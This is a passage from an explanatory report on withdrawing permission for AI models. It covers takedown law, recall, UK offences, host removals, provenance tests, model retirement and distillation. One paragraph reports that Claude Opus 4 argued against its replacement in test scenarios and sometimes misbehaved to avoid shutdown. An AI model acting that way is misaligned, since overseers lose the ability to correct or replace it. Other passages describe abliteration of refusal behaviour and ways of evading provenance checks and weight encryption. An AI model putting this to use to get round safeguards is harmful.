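The Act works better for people who never consented than for people who have changed their minds. The request must state that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and include any information that helps the platform see this. A performer who agreed to publication in 2025 and regrets it in 2027 may not be able to make that statement truthfully, at least about the original upload.

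It's less clear whether the duty extends to a model that makes such images. The Act relies on an older federal definition of "visual depiction", which includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". An adapter trained on photographs of one woman might meet that definition, because it is stored data that produces pictures of her when combined with an image model and a prompt. But the definition also mentions undeveloped film, which holds a picture somebody has already taken. The adapter holds no particular picture until someone writes a prompt, and it can also show her fully dressed. The woman must also identify the depiction she wants removed, which she can't do for an image that nobody has made yet. The better reading is that the duty covers only images.

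On sites where people share models, uploaders often illustrate a model's page with sample pictures. The woman can make the site remove the explicit samples within 48 hours, but the model that produced them stays available. In July 2026, two months after the removal duty began, a European watchdog found that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The watchdog put the share of tools with any moderation at 3% (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

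### Recall under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses two terms from product safety law. Under the Act, *withdrawing* an AI system means preventing it from being supplied any further, while *recalling* it means returning the copies that customers already have to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use.

National authorities can order either measure under Article 79 if a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the power belongs to the European Commission, which can request under Article 93 that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They don't depend on the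 licence, so a developer that published its model under Apache 2.0 could still receive such a request.

None of the three kinds of recall works well for weights that people have downloaded. Someone can return a file and keep a copy. Taking the model out of service is up to the person running it, and the provider can't disable it remotely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that nobody can close an open-weight model after its release. Some of its contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes the open GLM models, so the paper partly reflects a developer's view of its own product.

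Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If the Commission asked for a recall of the model, OpenAI could delete its own page, ask hosts to delete copies, write to the customers it knows and publish its reasons. Those steps would meet the definition's requirement of a measure "aiming to achieve" one of the three results, even if they failed to achieve it. OpenAI could therefore comply in full while most of the copies still worked.

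Car recalls work partly because owners want the repair. The same could be true of some models. If a developer discovers that its model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, businesses that use the model will want to replace it. They have much less reason to give up a model that works perfectly for them but harms other people, such as one that imitates an actor who has withdrawn her permission.

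Authorities can also act against businesses that use a model. If a European company has built a product on recalled weights and the product presents a risk, a national authority can order the company to withdraw the product. This could remove the model from many of the places where the public comes across it, though the order would not apply to hobbyists.

### Britain's offence of supplying nudification tools

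The UK has made it a crime to supply some models. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is wide enough to include an adapter. The offence covers what the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out, because it applies to the tool even if nobody has made an image with it.

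The test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think the supplier was offering the tool for that use. A general image model is therefore not automatically illegal because it can be misused. The supplier also has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use to make such images without the subject's consent. A hosted service can filter prompts and block users. Someone who publishes weights has fewer steps available, and could argue that he took those few or, less convincingly, that none were reasonable.

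Hosts have an exemption that works much like notice and takedown. A host that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out. A host that ignores a complaint clearly identifying a particular model could therefore face prosecution. The section doesn't require the host to tell the uploader or consider a reply, so a cautious host has an incentive to remove a doubtful file and leave it down.

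In October 2026 the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, guidance for the police on the new offence, which does not cover possession. *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists possession among the Act's new offences in a sentence about both nudification tools and generators of child abuse images, but the Act's possession offence applies only to the child abuse image generators. Someone who already has a nudification model on their laptop can keep it, although using it on another person without their consent may be a separate crime.

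### Britain's ban on possession

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It would apply to a man in his position if he had such a model.

Parliament has passed this offence, but the government's legislation website still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, on 25 August 2026. Section 255 lets the Secretary of State set the start date by regulations. When the government published its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in May, it was already illegal to make, possess or distribute the images, but not the models.

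According to the factsheet, the government wants to ban the models too because offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the adapted models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse material, discovered a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. These victims never gave permission, so they have nothing to withdraw. But the offence is the clearest example of a rule that applies to whoever holds a copy. Once it is in force, prosecutors won't need to show that the holder accepted a licence, that anyone owns the weights or that he received a notice. Possession continues for as long as he keeps the file, so having downloaded it before the start date would not excuse him.

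Someone who receives such a model without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time, and so does someone who didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Another provision allows the government to authorise organisations to hold these models for testing. The factsheet states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it is aimed at people who adapt a model for this purpose.

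The police still have to find the file. The Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares its contents with the police database of known images. The scan finds only what is already in the database, and the factsheet describes a database of images, not of models. An adapter that nobody has reported would presumably go unnoticed unless officers had other grounds to examine the device.

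A legislature could ban possession of any model whose subject has withdrawn permission, but the case for that is much weaker. Parliament could ban these generators outright because nobody has a legitimate private use for one. The actor's voice model was lawful when people downloaded it, and most of them use it to listen to novels. Under a possession ban, it would become illegal on the day she withdrew permission, so every holder would have to keep checking a public register of withdrawn models, and police would have to search private computers. That is a heavy burden to impose just to stop someone listening to a book in her voice at home, and a ban on supplying the model or using it publicly would prevent most of the harm without it.

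### What happened when hosts removed models

Before 2025, Civitai was the main place to find image models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 deepfake model variants there and on Hugging Face, downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Almost all (96%) targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most were adapters, which a person could make in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a good home graphics card.

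In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people. It was under pressure from new laws and card payment processors, and said it needed the change to continue talks with specialist payment firms. The ban removed far more than individual complaints could have, because no one had to find a model of herself and ask for its removal.

Some users had saved the files. In July, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the removed models were on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The comparison is rough because the Oxford count included some models that were never on Civitai, and the reporters can't have found every copy. People probably saved the most popular models first, so these copies could account for much more than a seventh of the demand.

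Hugging Face has a similar problem with models for hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse requests. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker wrote in November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, available to anyone who accepted some conditions, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other people also uploaded models openly meant for hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and said they had tested it on generating working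 ransomware.

Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others. Its content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". On this view, Hugging Face was right to judge by the label, and a model with a vaguer name could stay. But an uploader can then get around the policy by changing the label.

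### How a host could recognise a copy

The simplest way to recognise a removed file is by its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), from Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes how a platform compares uploads with a database of known illegal material and can remove a match without anyone having to look at it. New rules will require pornography sites to do this for abuse images and other platforms to do it for terrorist content.

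Hashing works on any file, including a model, though the rules are not about models. Renaming the actor's voice model doesn't change its hash, and two different files practically never share one by chance. But with the hashes people normally use for model files, changing a single weight by a millionth produces a completely different hash. Quantising or merging the model, or just saving it in another format, therefore defeats the check. Hashes work well against people who re-upload a file unchanged, which may be what most people do.

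A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, as Mistral did with the leaked miqu model. The developer must add it before release, and later changes may erase it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, examined watermarks meant to appear in the text an open model writes, and concluded that existing methods do not reliably survive merging, quantisation and fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues also warn that users can strip such marks by fine-tuning a model or editing its weights.

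Provenance tests need no preparation. They look for similarities that a derived version inherits from the original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that training begins with random weights. Two models that began from separate random weights should have no more in common than chance would produce, whereas a fine-tune keeps traces of its parent's starting point. The test works like this:

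1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are.
2. Make 99 shuffled copies of A. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so each copy does exactly the same job as A with its weights in different places.
3. Measure how similar each shuffled copy is to B.
4. If A and B are unrelated, the real A has no reason to match B better than the copies do. The chance that it comes first out of 100 is 1%.

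The method correctly identified the related pairs among all 210 that can be formed from 21 open models. An uploader could defeat this version by shuffling the weights, so the researchers developed a second test that first works out which units correspond. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a perfect score for another method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. With no false alarms in only 90 unrelated pairs, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

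If a service runs a model without releasing the weights, an investigator can only compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models, which would suggest that one was derived from the other. On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

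These figures would look much worse on a large repository, where few uploads are copies of the withdrawn model. Suppose a host checks a million models for 100 copies of a withdrawn one, using a test that finds 85% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It would find 85 copies and wrongly flag about 10,000 other models, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The test would be far more useful for checking a few suspicious uploads after a complaint. Casper and colleagues still list tracing where models come from among the open problems for open-weight safety.

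| What the uploader did | File hash | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed the file | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Quantised it | Misses it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| Fine-tuned or merged it | Misses it | Often finds it | Often finds it |
| Distilled it into a new model | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |

A further problem is that the actor cares more about whether a model sounds like her than about its ancestry. Her voice model is a fine-tune of the developer's general speech model, and so are many voices that have nothing to do with her, so a test for shared ancestry could flag them all. It would also miss a new clone that someone trained from a different speech model on her published audiobooks. The host would do better to generate speech with each suspicious model and compare it with hers, using speaker-recognition software.

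### Whether removal reduces use

One view is that removal is futile because the copies remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, notes that open-weight models cannot be recalled after release. The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face fit this view, as does the ease of making a replacement, which takes 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

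The other view is that most people use what is easy to find. Casper and colleagues write that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies remain. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished product to everyone. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to Tse and colleagues, so people who can't make their own version depend on someone else publishing one.

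These views are partly about different things. The first is about copies people already have, which a takedown doesn't affect, and the second is about new downloads. If the 15 million downloads in the Oxford study were spread evenly from November 2022 to the study's publication in spring 2025, there were about 16,000 a day. A host that removes the models immediately ends its own share of those downloads. Whether this reduces use depends on how many people get the models elsewhere.

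Counts of files can't answer that, and nobody has good figures for how many people looked for the models after Civitai's ban and gave up. The best measurements come from film piracy. In 2012, British internet providers had to block The Pirate Bay, then one of the most popular sources of pirated films. Danaher, Smith and Telang, with a colleague, found that this did little to increase the use of legal services, because people turned to other pirate sites, to mirrors or to tools for evading the block. In November 2014 the providers blocked 53 sites at once. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), by the same three economists, found that visits to those sites fell by 90% and visits to the sites that remained open did not increase. Total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%.

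If the same is true of models, removing one model from one site should achieve little, and removing a whole category from all the well-known sites should achieve much more. That would explain why it made little difference when Hugging Face took down a single hacking model while comparable ones remained easy to find. It also suggests that Civitai's ban would have been more effective if Hugging Face had adopted the same rule in the same week. But film fans could turn to cheap legal services such as Netflix. People who want sexual images of a particular woman have no legal alternative, so more of them may keep looking. Even the blocking that worked achieved only a 22% reduction.

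Friction probably works best for large models that are expensive to recreate and for users who are only curious. It works worst against a user determined to harm one person, whose model is cheap to remake. The voice actor's case is somewhere in between. Few strangers care about her voice specifically, and a listener who can't find it will probably pick another narrator. If the main repositories removed her model and checked new uploads for it, most of the casual use might end. This would not deter someone planning to defraud her relatives, because he needs only a few seconds of her speech to make a new model.

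## Retiring a model that only its developer hosts

Websites struggle to remove the actor's voice model because strangers already have copies. If the speech company had never published the weights, it could have ended all use of the model by turning off its own servers. Large AI companies retire hosted models this way several times a year, usually to free computing power for newer models rather than because anybody has withdrawn permission. These retirements show how much withdrawing consent could achieve if one company controlled the weights.

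### How a provider retires a model

Customers' programs send requests to a hosted model through an API, and each request includes the model's name. Many names contain a date. A company that requests claude-opus-4-5-20251101, for example, gets that version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 until Anthropic retires it. Google Cloud also offers aliases that always point to the latest stable version of a model, so customers who use them move to new versions automatically.

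To retire a model, the provider announces a date and recommends a replacement. After that date, the provider refuses requests for the old model. At Anthropic and Google, a program that still requests it normally gets a 404 error, the code a web browser gets for a missing page.

Developers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*. It gave 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but exactly 60 for Opus 4.5 in November 2026. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old model a month before it retires.

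OpenAI does not always seem to keep to its minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of each from the API on 14 January 2027, which is 92 days' notice. In a thread title on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained that this was "without required notice". OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it lists no reason for these retirements.

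The advance notice that protects customers would delay the actor's withdrawal, as in ElevenLabs' voice library. OpenAI's exception for compliance would presumably let it act immediately on a court order, but a letter from the actor might not be enough.

Customers can want the opposite of what the actor wants. Another thread on the same forum asks OpenAI not to retire two text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter". Neither the actor nor the customers can decide whether a hosted voice keeps running.

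### Fine-tunes and cloud partners

A customer's fine-tune usually can't outlast the model it came from. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the original. If a provider stores fine-tunes as adapters, they can't run without the original model's weights.

If the publisher had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its talking guide's replies, it would lose the fine-tuned model on 14 January 2027. It would also have trouble making another at OpenAI, which is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service and will accept no new jobs after 6 January. But if the publisher had kept its training examples, it could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model, which no provider can retire. A retirement can therefore push customers towards models that are harder to withdraw.

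OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its service that stores customers' reusable prompts. It advises customers to move the text of those prompts into their own programs, where OpenAI can't delete it.

Cloud companies also complicate retirement, because they sell access to models that other companies developed. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates itself. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own schedules, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, retires fine-tuned models on a different schedule from the originals. Listings can differ even within one company. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer points out that one Google platform listed no shutdown date for that model, while another listed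 20 October 2026.

The actor would therefore have to find out which other companies run the model. This is still much easier than finding unknown people who run copies on their own computers, because the developer knows its partners and has contracts with them. But unless those contracts let the developer demand an immediate shutdown, its partners may keep running the model after the developer retires it.

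A model's name can also stay in use after the model is retired. On 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for its Gemini 2.5 models, so programs that request them may continue to work. If Google sends those requests to a newer model, as "automatic routing" suggests, a reply under the old name doesn't prove that the old model is still running.

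### Ending access and keeping the weights

Retiring a model satisfies a demand to stop running it, but under none of these policies does the developer promise to delete it. Google calls its retired models "permanently deactivated", which describes access and doesn't specify what happens to the files. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which would require keeping the weights.

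In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcripts with the weights. It will record any preferences the model has about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

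Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks a gentler retirement process might reduce a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the scenario left it no ethical way to object, sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

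Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model available, because stored weights need only disk space. Anthropic says that the cost of serving models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, since each needs computing capacity.

Anthropic tried out the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for those users.

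Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, and Anthropic did more than it had promised. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In the interviews, the model also expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, and when the model agreed, the company promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them, and would rarely veto one.

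Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more. It says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

These commitments suit people who want a model to remain available, but they conflict with a demand for deletion. If the actor's recordings had helped train such a model, retiring it would stop ordinary customers from using it, but the company's own promise would still require it to keep what the model had learned from her. The published commitments contain no exception for people whose data was used in training. A regulator's order to delete the model would override a voluntary promise, but a request from one person might not. The company can also bring the model back as long as the weights exist.

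### Whether a model could consent

When a company asks a model about the model's own deployment, the answer might seem to be a kind of consent. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz calls the company's commitments excellent first steps and wants more ways to keep old models accessible. His post also includes a sceptic's view that today's language models are a "stateless bag of floating point numbers", cloned and killed off a billion times a day, which would leave nobody to ask. A reply in the post compares the models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, who can't form new memories. Such people still have wishes that others ought to respect, so a lack of lasting memory can't by itself disqualify a model from being consulted.

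Training is a bigger obstacle than memory to treating a model's answers as consent. The company asking for permission also trains the model, so it could in principle train it to agree. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviews with models before retirement are an imperfect guide to their preferences, because the answers may depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company.

Consent also requires that a refusal could have changed something. The blog comes closest to meeting this condition, since Opus 3 could have turned down the suggestion. The retirement does not meet it, because Anthropic had already made that decision. The answers may still be worth recording in case models turn out to have interests. *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, takes roughly this position. It calls the commitments a good precedent but expresses doubt that storing weights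 does much for the models themselves.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown fond of the older model's warm, talkative manner and complained loudly. Because OpenAI still had the weights, it was able to restore the model for paying customers within days.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o a second time, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people, some of whom campaigned under the slogan #keep4o. This time OpenAI did remove the model, on 13 February. It said that the earlier complaints had influenced its newer models, and pointed users to settings that make those models friendlier or more enthusiastic.

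The model remained in use elsewhere. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* gives the dates for Azure, where Microsoft planned to automatically move some customers to a newer model.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, standard deployments | 31 March 2026 |
| Azure, other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, remaining dated versions | 14 January 2027 |

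For eleven months after GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT, anyone willing to use the API could still talk to a version of it, though not necessarily the version they missed. An undated API model, chatgpt-4o-latest, tracked the version in ChatGPT. In the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a developer notes that this model was due to end on 17 February, four days after the ChatGPT version. The versions that lasted longer dated from August and November 2024.

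People who want the persona back after that have to imitate it:

- They can write a prompt that describes its manner and give it to another model. This is easy, but captures only what they can put into words.
- They can add saved conversations to the prompt as examples. The new model can then copy habits that nobody thought to describe, such as how GPT-4o opened a reply or changed the subject.
- They can fine-tune an open-weight model on a large collection of saved conversations. This takes more work, but produces a model that OpenAI can't retire.

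An imitation can feel right to the person who made it without being very close, because they know what they hope to find and a few familiar phrases may be enough to persuade them. A better test would show regular users pairs of replies to the same message, one from GPT-4o and one from the imitation, without saying which is which. If they picked the original about half the time, they could not tell the difference. The test should also include long conversations, because much of what people missed was how the model responded over weeks.

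Unless OpenAI sells them continued access, people outside the company can run this test with new messages only until the API shutdown. After that, they will have only old transcripts to compare with. Users can keep building imitations of GPT-4o indefinitely, but will find it much harder to show how good the imitations are.

### Models that learned from the hosted one

People can also distill a hosted model for unsentimental reasons, by saving its answers and training a new model on them. The provider can close the distiller's account, but the saved answers and the new model are on somebody else's machines.

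NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three US security agencies say the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. They allege that the companies hid behind resellers of API access known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

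The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o's output to train Kimi K2, whose weights are public. If that is true, something of GPT-4o will survive in an open-weight model after OpenAI shuts the original down, even if OpenAI deletes every copy it has. Kimi K2 wouldn't necessarily behave like GPT-4o, because distillation passes on what the developer asked about, and the skills that the agencies say Moonshot extracted include mathematics and software engineering but not a chatty manner.

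In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Retiring an older model would do little to hinder a distiller that switches this quickly.

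In September Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its Kimi service. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and said that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because every forwarded question needs a new answer from Claude, Anthropic can stop the forwarding by closing the accounts, but it can't take back any exchanges that Moonshot kept.

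ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' advisory, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (相, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic's head of threat research accepts part of this. According to 林, he told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models and that he objects to doing it without permission.

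A Moonshot employee gave a more specific answer in July, after a White House official said the company had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable for its Kimi K3 model. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but it doesn't rule out a final round of training on them. Fable 5 may also have been available longer than Xia said, since Anthropic guarantees it until at least 9 June 2027 and such guarantees seem to run for a year from release.

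The public evidence is uneven. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claims about K3. The agencies' later advisory is more detailed, but its dates don't quite fit together. It places DeepSeek's collection between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, and that model's version name carries the date 29 September 2025. DeepSeek may have continued past mid-2025. Anthropic could see the traffic on its own servers, so its counts of requests are better evidence than its account of what competitors did with the answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute.

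Providers can make distillation harder. The agencies recommend sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, though customers who are wrongly suspected could also get worse answers. Anthropic says it has reduced the rate of distillation by more than 90%. These defences work only before the answers leave the provider's servers.

Some developers permit distillation. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on output from its R1 model and published the resulting smaller models, and it allows others to use R1's output in the same way, as 林 notes. If DeepSeek regretted this, closing its own service would not affect any of those models. Shutting down the actor's hosted voice would likewise not affect the model that a stranger distilled from it, even if the speech company had never published the weights.

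### Checking that the weights are gone

Even if the model had no descendants, the actor would have to take the company's word that it had deleted its own copies. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He writes about governments that want to be sure a rival has destroyed a dangerous model, but his reasons apply equally to an ordinary one.

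Training alone produces many copies. A developer spreads a large model over many chips, often with several complete copies running at once, and regularly saves the weights as checkpoints so that training can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model. An inspector who watched the developer delete the final file would also have to find all the checkpoints.

The files are small enough to hide. Barnett puts the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single disk and takes less than fifteen minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Someone could have taken a copy months before anyone asked for deletion, so even perfect surveillance after the request could not rule that out.

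Tamper-proof logs of everything that happened during training would help, but Barnett points out that someone might extract the weights without leaving an entry. A chip's power use or electromagnetic signals can reveal the numbers it is processing, and the developer could measure both much more easily than an outsider because the chips are in its own building.

A company that has deleted every copy of a model's weights may be unable to prove it. An outsider can show that the weights still exist by finding a working copy, but no similar discovery would show that they don't.

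Partial checks are better at showing that a company has stopped using a model than at showing that it has deleted every copy. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and an inspector examines 100 of them at random. If the company is still serving the model to the public from 50 machines, the inspector has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has stopped serving the model but kept a hidden copy on one machine, the chance of finding that copy is only 10%. The inspector would have to examine 950 machines to raise that chance to 95%, and would still miss any copy stored on a disk elsewhere.

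Barnett suggests monitoring chips after a dangerous model has been trained, either to detect forbidden kinds of work or to confirm that the chips run only approved models. A hidden copy would still exist, but it would be hard to use on any monitored machine. Monitoring wouldn't catch someone who ran the model on unmonitored machines. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, while running it takes only a few, so there are many more places to run a model than to train one.

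The actor needs less certainty than a government would want. She could ask the company for a list of every place it had stored her voice, a signed statement that it had deleted the files, and permission for an auditor to check the list against its storage records and backups. The auditor could find a forgotten checkpoint or a copy held by a cloud partner. Such oversights are probably more common than deliberate concealment. If the company lied in the signed statement and her voice turned up again, she would also have a stronger case against it. But these steps wouldn't reveal a copy that an employee had taken home before the audit.

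## Designs that keep permission revocable

An auditor has trouble proving that a company deleted its weights because any overlooked copy still works. Before release, developers can prepare for a later withdrawal of consent by restricting who gets the weights, encrypting them, keeping each contributor's part separate, or leaving contested data out of training.

### Controlling who gets the weights

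If the speech company only hosts the actor's voice, it can stop new use at any time, though customers keep their audio and can distil a model from it. But customers have to send their text to somebody else's machines. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) describes a report that these companies had limited their use of advanced models to protect their intellectual property. Google Cloud says organisations that must keep their data on their own premises have historically been unable to use the latest AI.

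Under a gated release, people apply for the weights and the developer approves them one by one. The developer then has an agreement with each recipient and a list of addresses, so it can at least tell them all that permission has ended. But it has to trust them to delete their copies, and a single recipient can leak the weights to the public, as someone did with LLaMA about a week after Meta announced it.

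In a staged release, the developer gives the model to more people over time, or publishes weaker versions first. OpenAI did the latter with GPT-2 in 2019. The speech company could host the actor's voice for six months before deciding whether to publish the weights. That would let the actor hear what customers do with her voice before any publication, which would still be irreversible.

### Weights that stay encrypted

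In December 2026 Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were becoming available inside customers' data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). A developer that allows this would want customers to be able to run the weights but not to copy them in readable form.

Secure hardware makes this possible, within limits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. The chip maker NVIDIA sells graphics processors (GPUs) with this feature. In outline, it works like this:

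1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the customer.
2. The customer starts a program that the developer has approved in the protected area.
3. The hardware measures the program and signs a report of what is running. NVIDIA's GPUs sign with a private key that the company builds into each chip during manufacture.
4. A key-release service compares the report with the developer's policy. If they match, it sends the decryption key into the protected area.
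5. The program decrypts the weights there and answers the customer's requests.

The developer withdraws permission by telling the service to stop releasing the key. The developer can also destroy every copy of the key, which makes all copies of the encrypted file useless, including forgotten backups. Of these designs, this comes closest to remote deletion, but it doesn't affect models already trained on the output.

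The weak point is the last step, when a computer multiplies the weights by other numbers and so needs their actual values. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for large models. The weights therefore exist in readable form inside a machine in the customer's building. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not protect against physical attack, side channels (signals such as power use that reveal what a chip is processing), vulnerable code inside the protected area, or a compromised key-release administrator. An attacker who succeeds once has an ordinary file of weights that can be used without a key.

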